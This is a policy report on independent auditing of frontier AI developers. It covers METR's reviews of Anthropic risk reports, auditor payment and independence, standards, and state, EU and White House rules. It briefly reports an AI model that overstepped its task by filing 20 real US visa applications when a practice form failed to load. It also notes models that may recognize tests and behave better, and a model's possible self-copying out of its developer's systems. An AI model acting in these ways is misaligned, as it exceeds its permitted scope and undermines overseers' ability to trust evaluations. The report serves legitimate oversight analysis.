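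Level 4 combines several methods, so that a company would have to defeat all of them. Special hardware would attest to what the company was running, and auditors would take some of the hardware apart to check for tampering. Separate teams would try to fool the monitoring. Rewards for whistleblowers would make a conspiracy riskier, because any member could profit by exposing it.

Giving auditors deeper access also gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it regards both incidents as near misses. An auditor that held a company's model weights or security plans would need to protect them as well as the company does.

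One way to reduce this risk is to station auditors inside the company, as US regulators do at nuclear plants and the largest banks. Another is to use a data diode, a device that lets information flow in only one direction. It could send auditors a small, agreed set of facts about a data center, such as whether it was still running the audited model, without giving anyone a way to send anything back in.

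### METR's reviews of developers' risk reports

METR's reviews are the closest published examples of such audits so far. Brundage and colleagues count its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk among the first at level 1. Sabotage here means actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report and an internal critique of it and interviewed key employees, and the exchange led to revisions of both the report and the review (METR, 2025).

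METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers read the unredacted version and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found significant problems in the reasoning behind three of the report's four main claims.

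They disagreed with Anthropic on two major points. They thought its alignment tests were weaker than Anthropic believed, because the model might recognize a test and behave better. They also saw little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities, since Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff. They said they would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Nobody has that kind of evidence before a release, when it would be most useful.

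Non-public information also changed the reviewers' assessment. Anthropic told METR privately that a test of the model's ability to carry out secret side tasks had methodological problems, and that the true score was probably lower than the published one. This made the reviewers slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more suspicious of the report's other experiments. They thought Anthropic's five redactions in the public version were reasonable overall, but that it could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside.

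METR also ran a pilot assessment of the risk of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

The terms of access have varied, even with the same developer. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

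For METR's next, more detailed assessment of Anthropic, a small team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staffing data, computing use and the performance of unreleased models. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

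According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessment team found most informative. The contract let METR disclose this and describe how much its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, although they can't check it.

The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private report put the figure only just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic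 risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Testing a public model could not have revealed the difference between the two versions of the report.

The 11-week assessment had some features of level 2, including interviews and internal records. But it covered only one question, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR's reviews concern sabotage, misalignment and automated research, so they don't establish whether criminals could steal a company's weights. The review of Opus 4.6 did consider whether the model might copy itself out of Anthropic's systems, which is a different threat from theft by criminals.

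More such work may follow. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. In response, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Both companies had also sought control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters investigation summarized in Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*. In December, the two companies and four others voluntarily pledged to hire external auditors by the end of the month, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

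### Whether companies act on outside findings

An audit achieves little if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of how companies respond. Stephen Casper and three coauthors collected 449 evaluations of frontier AI that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 separate findings and classed 211 as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be credible hazards by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

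The researchers set criteria in advance for a significant risk, and 179 findings met them. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response. A company counted as having responded only if it described a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

In only 25 of the 179 cases could the public see that a company had taken suitable action because of the finding. Companies may have acted on some of the other 86%. A company that quietly fixed a jailbreak would count as not having responded, and findings from the summer of 2026 may have had little time to produce a response. The study is therefore better evidence of how often the public can verify a company's response than of how often companies respond. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on policy,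 but only one led to binding government action.

Casper and coauthors compared AI evaluation with oversight in industries such as food, drugs and finance, and called for formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes. Casper also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two works do not independently support stricter oversight. But these procedures would be easy to try. An audit report could list each recommendation with the company's reply, a deadline and the date the auditor confirmed the fix. Outsiders could then tell whether a company had fixed a problem without announcing it or had left it unfixed.

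### Box-ticking, outdated methods and false reassurance

Once a company knows the criteria for an audit, it may try to pass the audit rather than improve its security. For example, it could review each month who can copy the model weights but never remove anyone's access. Brundage and colleagues would respond by keeping the goals general, letting auditors choose their own methods and including real attacks. This should help, but it leaves more to the auditors' judgment, and companies could look for lenient ones. Whether it works therefore depends partly on who pays and accredits the auditors.

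Auditing methods may also lag behind the models, because standards often take years to change while models change in months. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko), Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research nonprofit Transluce, describes experiments in which models behaved differently depending on who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognized the person, but that of newer models does not.

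Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that such samples don't help anticipate new problems. Auditors could use both samples and planned tests, since each covers a weakness of the other. A large part of an audit doesn't depend on the model's behavior, such as checking the list of people who can copy its weights. That list goes out of date quickly, but auditors can reuse the method for checking it.

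False reassurance is harder to prevent. Much of the public thinks a financial audit guarantees that there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its assurance level and what the audit left out. That will help careful readers, but a company can still advertise that it passed an independent audit without mentioning the level. The danger is greatest at level 1, where auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. Some other professions wouldn't call such a limited examination an audit, and AI companies could avoid some confusion by calling it a review.

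Chiodo also argues that a company that reserves the right to redact an audit has "already lost the game in terms of safety". METR's November assessment suggests that this goes too far, because METR could still publish an unwelcome conclusion and disclose that most of its best evidence was missing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised that the company won't redact findings just because they are unfavorable. But outsiders can't check that promise from a redacted report, so someone independent of the company would have to read the full version and judge each redaction, as METR did with the five in the Opus 4.6 report.

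## Standards, payment and the independence of auditors

An auditor who wants more work from a company has a reason to please it, even if the contract promises full independence. AI developers mostly choose their own outside evaluators, and often pay them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that wanted a top rating for a package of mortgages could try different rating agencies until one agreed to give it. Lenient agencies won business, and investors bought risky loans that had been rated safe. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it in consulting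 fees and ignored signs of fraud.

An auditor can favor a client without lying, for example by agreeing to a narrow scope or accepting a manager's explanation without checking it. Readers of the report can't easily detect this. The Enron and rating agency cases are famous because they ended badly, so they don't show how much damage the payment arrangement usually does. A field experiment in India measured that damage in one industry.

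### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years and barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

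Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, estimated that a proper audit would cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common kind in their study. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Of the 473 factories in the study, 233 were in a randomly chosen group that used the new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

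- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

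The colleges also took readings at some of the factories under the old system, where 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked more plausible. Under the new system, false reports were 23 percentage points less common, a drop of about 80%. About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The largest cuts were at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

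Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement in reporting remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems. The new system therefore got the same firms to report more honestly, rather than just attracting more honest firms.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report, and if factories chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in customers.

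### What carries over to AI

The result is a reason not to rely on certificates and rotation, since Gujarat had both and its audits were still unreliable. It is also good evidence that how auditors are paid and assigned can change what they report. But Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries, and AI differs from factory pollution in several ways.

Two teams can measure the same pollutant at the same pipe with the same method. Evaluators can repeat a benchmark in a similar way if they have the same version of the model, the same harness and enough runs. A judgment about whether a company's managers would act on a warning is harder to repeat. If a fund paid auditors for agreeing with a second team on such judgments, the auditors might learn to give whatever opinion they expected from the other team.

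There are also far fewer AI audits. In Gujarat, each reading had a 20% chance of being repeated, so an auditor who falsified ten readings had an 89% chance that at least one would be checked. At the same rate, an AI auditor who completed two audits a year would have only a 36% chance that either would be repeated. It would be better to check a fifth of the evidence in every audit, by rerunning some tests and re-examining some logs.

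Randomly assigning auditors is also harder, because few people have the right skills and they need time to learn a developer's systems. Finally, Gujarat's regulator could fine a factory or cut off its electricity. More honest AI audits may change companies' behavior less if nobody can penalize a company for a bad result.

### How AI evaluators are paid

Some evaluators charge developers for their work. The nonprofit FAR.AI says on its page *We are committed to transparency* that it charges to avoid subsidizing private companies, and it promises strict safeguards for its independence. Its reason is fair, since free testing would spend donors' money on work that wealthy companies can afford. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues think evaluators should not sell advice to the companies they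 evaluate, a rule that would have applied to Arthur Andersen.

Other evaluators refuse fees but accept free use of the models. AVERI, Brundage's nonprofit, takes no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, but accepts credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Credits don't pay anyone's salary, so they create a weaker conflict of interest than fees do. But if a company withdrew its credits, an evaluator that relied on them would struggle to run its tests.

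AVERI also took no payment for testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the summer of 2026. It used a secure enclave, so Google never saw the questions. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and the public got a description of the method but no safety score. The public may therefore not learn what an evaluator found, even when the evaluator is financially independent of the company.

Philanthropy pays for much of the rest. Fortune reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million when it launched in January, toward the $13 million it wanted to fund 14 staff for two years. Its donors included Fathom, which promotes licensed private verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, so some of the money came from organizations with a stake in more auditing. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too small and unpredictable to support the whole field.

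Governments pay for institutes such as AISI. This removes the financial tie to developers, but leaves the institutes dependent on politicians for their budgets.

### Five remedies

Koivula and Tlaie want each leading AI company to pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company, into a common fund. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators. At the costs Brundage and colleagues estimate, even $10 million would buy at least 16 audits at the lowest assurance level.

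The companies' industry body would start this fund, and nothing in the plan would stop a dissatisfied company from leaving. Kalkar and colleagues would make payment a legal duty and bar companies and evaluators from managing the fund. They cite the board that reviews Meta's decisions about online content as an example of the problem with voluntary funding. Meta put $130 million into an independent trust for the board, but the trust still depends on Meta to top it up.

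*Assigned auditors.* Brundage has suggested a simpler rule, that "auditees can pay but not select". Kalkar and colleagues propose a version in which evaluators would submit plans for each job, and a committee would compare prices only among the plans that were good enough. The company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or the wrong skills, but couldn't pick a replacement. This would prevent companies from choosing lenient evaluators, but the committee would need enough qualified evaluators to choose from.

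An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer may go easy on it. A cooling-off period, which would ban evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after auditing it, would reduce this temptation. It would also discourage people from becoming evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues report that the small pool of qualified people already overlaps heavily with developers' staff. Many of them share friends and assumptions about which risks matter, and neither a cooling-off period nor a pooled fund would change that.

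Evaluators could start publishing their fees, shareholdings and past jobs now. This would help readers judge their reports, but evaluators would still want their clients to hire them again.

After the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the work of financial auditors. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar overseer for AI. It would review a random selection of audits, the most consequential ones, and any that drew credible complaints. They also suggest giving evaluators test cases disguised as ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do. For example, an overseer could add three unauthorized accounts to a company's access list and see whether the auditors reported them.

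The Gujarat results support combining assignment, pooled payment and repeat checks rather than adopting only one. Disclosure and cooling-off periods are easier to introduce, but the experiment didn't test them. Kalkar and colleagues note that most of the institutions their plan needs don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work.

### What the standards require

A fund or overseer also needs a way to tell good work from bad. Standards can help by specifying what evaluators must test and report, and who is competent to do the testing.

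The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. This voluntary guidance, from government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, covers tests that a program or another AI model can grade. It recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure before they start, record the exact model and settings, state whether safeguards were on, and report the uncertainty in the result. It also recommends that people check a sample of the grades when a model does the grading.

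The guidance also recommends that evaluators use a handful of the test questions to explore the model's behavior, use 70–80% to improve the prompts, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score, so that tuning the prompts can't inflate it.

The guidance excludes red-teaming, uplift trials, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't fully cover most of the evidence about AI-enabled hacking. Its authors think many of the practices also suit agents, though, and the network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

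In the United States, NIST has drafted a document on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, which the international guidance builds on. The draft was open for comment until March 31, 2026. NIST has also published AI 800-3, which gives statistical methods for measuring the uncertainty in benchmark scores. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which NIST released in August, proposes a four-stage method for designing a test around an organization's own goals. None of these documents sets a score that a model has to reach.

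NIST is also preparing a draft for an international standard on testing. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) would define terms such as "testing" and "validation" and help organizations choose suitable methods without prescribing any.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how a company manages its AI, and a company that meets it can have its management system certified. The rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, were published in July 2025 and add to the general rules for certifying management systems, according to ISO (2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that the rules include specific criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff because the market is new. The company chooses and pays its certifier, so even a competent certifier can have a conflict of interest.

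Evaluators have also written a standard for themselves, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organizations, planned to release it at the forum's public launch, which Transluce announced in *AI Evaluator Forum*. According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1 bars people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it.

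Accreditation means that an independent body has assessed the auditor. It exists for firms that certify management systems, but Kalkar and colleagues found no criteria or institutions for accrediting people who evaluate AI models. The accord that the White House announced with AI companies in September calls for independent assessments but doesn't define who is qualified to do them or what independence means, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would benefit from a stricter definition.

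### An invented test report

Suppose a developer hires a firm to test a new model called Heron. The firm gives Heron 200 written questions about hacking, and another model grades the answers. Heron gets 24 right, or 12%. The firm concludes in its report that "Heron cannot carry out a serious cyberattack".

| Problem with the report | Would the standards expose it? |
|---|---|
| It omits Heron's version and settings, and whether safeguards were on | Yes, the international guidance requires these details |
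| It gives no margin of error | Yes, under the same guidance |
| The firm improved its prompts on the same 200 questions | Yes, if the firm kept the records that the guidance recommends |
| Nobody checked the grades | Yes, the guidance calls for human checks on a sample |
| The firm planned ten runs but reported only five | Probably, if it registered its plan in advance |
| The lead tester owns shares in the developer | Yes, under AEF-1's rule on shares |
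| The firm gets 60% of its income from the developer | Not under the rule on shares |
| The conclusion goes far beyond the questions | Only partly, because the guidance doesn't cover interpretation |
| The developer commissioned three reports and published the most favorable | No |

The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how technical failures and pressure to launch can lead a company to report fewer runs than it planned, so the missing runs are not necessarily a sign of dishonesty. Readers still need to know that runs are missing, because someone may have chosen which five to report.

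Fixing the technical problems would make the score more reliable, though not necessarily more precise. The 95% interval for 24 correct answers out of 200 is about 8–17%. If the firm kept only 50 questions for the final score and Heron got six right, the interval would widen to about 5–24%. The wider interval is worth accepting for a more reliable score, but the firm would need more questions to recover the lost precision.

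Even a complete and accurate score sheet wouldn't support the report's conclusion, because Heron might answer written questions badly and still break into a network when it has tools and many attempts. STREAM, the reporting standard for biology tests, would at least require the firm to say which threat the questions represent, and OpenAI's playbook would call for testing with a setup that a capable attacker might use. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wouldn't help, because a certifier doesn't rerun the test.

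The unpublished reports are the most serious problem. Readers can't learn about them from the published one, however carefully they compare it with the standards. If a public register listed each evaluation before it began, readers could see that two reports were missing. A fund that commissioned the evaluations could easily keep such a register.

### Setting standards early

Early standards can lock in poor tests. A standard that had named Cybench as the official test of hacking ability would already be out of date, because Cybench no longer distinguishes the best models from one another. Kalkar and colleagues count about two months between leading developers' releases, so other tests may not last long either. They also worry that evaluation could turn into cheap, streamlined checklists with little scientific value.

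NIST keeps its proposed standard general because testing methods are changing too quickly for detailed rules. This avoids writing a bad method into the standard, but it also gives evaluators more room to choose a convenient method. The firm that tested Heron could probably claim to have followed such a standard.

It makes more sense to standardize reporting before particular tests. Evaluators could be required now to report the model version, the number of runs, the margin of error and who paid, because this information will still be needed after today's benchmarks are obsolete. Particular tests could have an expiry date, or stop being standard once the best models all score close to 100%. Kalkar and colleagues similarly want requirements to grow as methods mature, and want evaluators to say when no reliable method exists for a question.

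The choice also depends on who writes the rules. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company's seats on the ISO/IEC committee for AI, on a consortium led by NIST, and in several industry groups. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI companies. Developers know their systems better than anyone, so a committee without them might write tests that don't work. But they have a reason to prefer requirements they already meet. Evaluators have interests too, since a standard like AEF-1 could bring them better access and more work.

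Outsiders can comment on NIST's drafts. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for example, researchers drew on their work on the reliability of AI agents. Outsiders will have less opportunity to comment once the proposed testing standard moves from NIST to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in the ISO/IEC process. If the international committee takes up the standard, NIST expects to have no more influence over the final text than any ordinary contributor.

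## What laws and government agreements require companies to show

NIST guidelines and ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. A few laws now require the largest developers to publish or report evidence that companies used to share only by choice. The White House has mostly relied on voluntary agreements.

| Rule | Force | What the public gets | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
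| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | State officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | A safety framework | State officials |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law from January 2027 | A framework, model reports and some audit results | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Law since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Summaries, where needed to deal with a risk | The European Commission, and in many cases outside evaluators |
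| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Nothing so far | Federal testers |
| White House accord | Voluntary | A plan for safety controls | An auditor that each company hires |

### California and New York

SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, protects unreleased model weights and uses outside evaluators. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The company may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

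SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a company is following its framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a framework promised that biological-weapon filters covered every user, a gap like the one in Anthropic's contractor chats could break the law, because the company would not have followed its framework. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to look for such a gap.

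An employee might find it, and SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports. An engineer who doesn't work on safety would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in Anthropic's legal threshold. A company can therefore comply fully with the law while disclosing very little about whether its model makes ransomware cheaper.

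The frameworks vary in quality. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that some of the frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The deadlines probably helped get the frameworks published, but some were still too imprecise for an outsider to tell whether the company had broken them.

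SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence about the results, and gives public bodies some power to check what the companies say. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way out of a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait.

Ten months after the law took effect, the checking was still the less developed part. Ziosi and colleagues list basic choices California faces, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. They conclude that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The study is mainly a guide to putting the law into practice, so it is better evidence of what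 the law lacks than of whether it has made anyone safer. Several contributors have a stake in the subject. One writer has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold, and the state has already opened registration for the companies the law covers. Starting January 1, 2027, they must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

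### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, is the first state law to require one every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. The law also sets rules for access and for keeping and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on the wording of this one.

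An Illinois auditor could discover that a company had switched off a filter it had promised to run. Vague promises are harder to audit. If a framework commits the company only to "appropriate" protection for model weights, an auditor who finds some protection in place may have to report that the company complied. How useful the audits are will therefore depend partly on how much detail the state requires in the frameworks.

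Illinois will also need qualified auditors by 2028, and other states have done more to define who qualifies. California passed two laws this year. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 calls for a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which lawmakers could take up in early 2027.

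### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act gives officials more power to check a company's claims than any of the state laws do. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

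A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code of practice that the Commission published in 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply and show this in some other way. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They have to publish summaries only if that is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk, so the Commission may learn far more than the public does.

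The code requires outside evaluators in addition to a company's own tests, with two exceptions. A company can skip them if it shows that its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and properly but couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must take the missing evaluation into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. So few people are qualified that this exception could apply often, and outsiders would need to see the record of the search to know whether the company had tried.

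Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their developers, The Next Web reported that month. The EU AI Act also lets the Commission demand documents, appoint independent experts and ask for deeper access to models than the public has. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

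### The unpublished federal framework

President Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" on June 2, 2026 (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). He had canceled an earlier signing in May, objecting to the text and saying that nothing should get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). The final order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

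Officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews by the August 1 deadline. Semafor reported that they then briefed selected companies, and that other companies could find it hard to decide whether to join a process they hadn't seen. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. The public doesn't know which models it covers, what the thresholds are, or which "trusted partners" get early access. The order lets officials classify the benchmarking process and has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as covered. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still withholding the framework.

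The government has good reason to classify some details of its testing, such as the tasks that test whether a model can attack a particular weapons system. It seems to have less reason to withhold how many models it has tested, how long it had to test them, or whether any developer changed a model as a result. Without these facts, the public learns almost nothing about safety when a company says it "worked with the government before release."

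The reviews may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. The government imposed export controls on Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order, and OpenAI later limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing. If it does, neither the public nor most applicants can read the licensing criteria.

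### The White House accord

The clearest federal commitment to outside checking is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Trump published on his social network. He signed it on September 29 with Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. (The White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX.) Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general, so the accord also covers existing systems.

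Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
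- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

This structure would suit a level 2 audit because it directs the auditor to the company's controls as well as its models. But the accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It also sets no qualifications for auditors, and Desai points out that a firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them.

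On December 3, the companies agreed on deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December 31, each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

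The companies will choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will apply. In September the auditor's task was to assess whether controls work, but the December statement describes someone hired "to monitor model safety". A company might claim to have met the December description by paying for some model tests, without letting anyone examine how it protects its weights.

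The auditors will report to the board committee. The December commitments require the companies to announce only one document, the plan for controls, so the public may never see an audit report, a summary or even the auditor's name. Stan lists no deadline for fully implementing the controls. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the statement doesn't define the "critical areas" the controls should cover, and that the task force will communicate with the companies through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

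Industry may also write the standards. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and that Clayton may let them set up a self-regulatory organization.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would require the largest AI companies to submit their language models to independent audits. OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September, when it was before the House as H.R. 9925. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called the endorsement the company's first support for a federal mandate of this kind. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

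### Twenty visa applications

One of Anthropic's testing incidents shows how differently these rules treat the same event. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August.

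Anthropic discovered the problem in late September. It told the State Department on October 8 and the Super Intelligence Force on October 9, then published an account that evening. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the account didn't name the agency. The public learned the most checkable details, including the number of applications, from the State Department, the agency affected. An official there said that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had compromised its systems.

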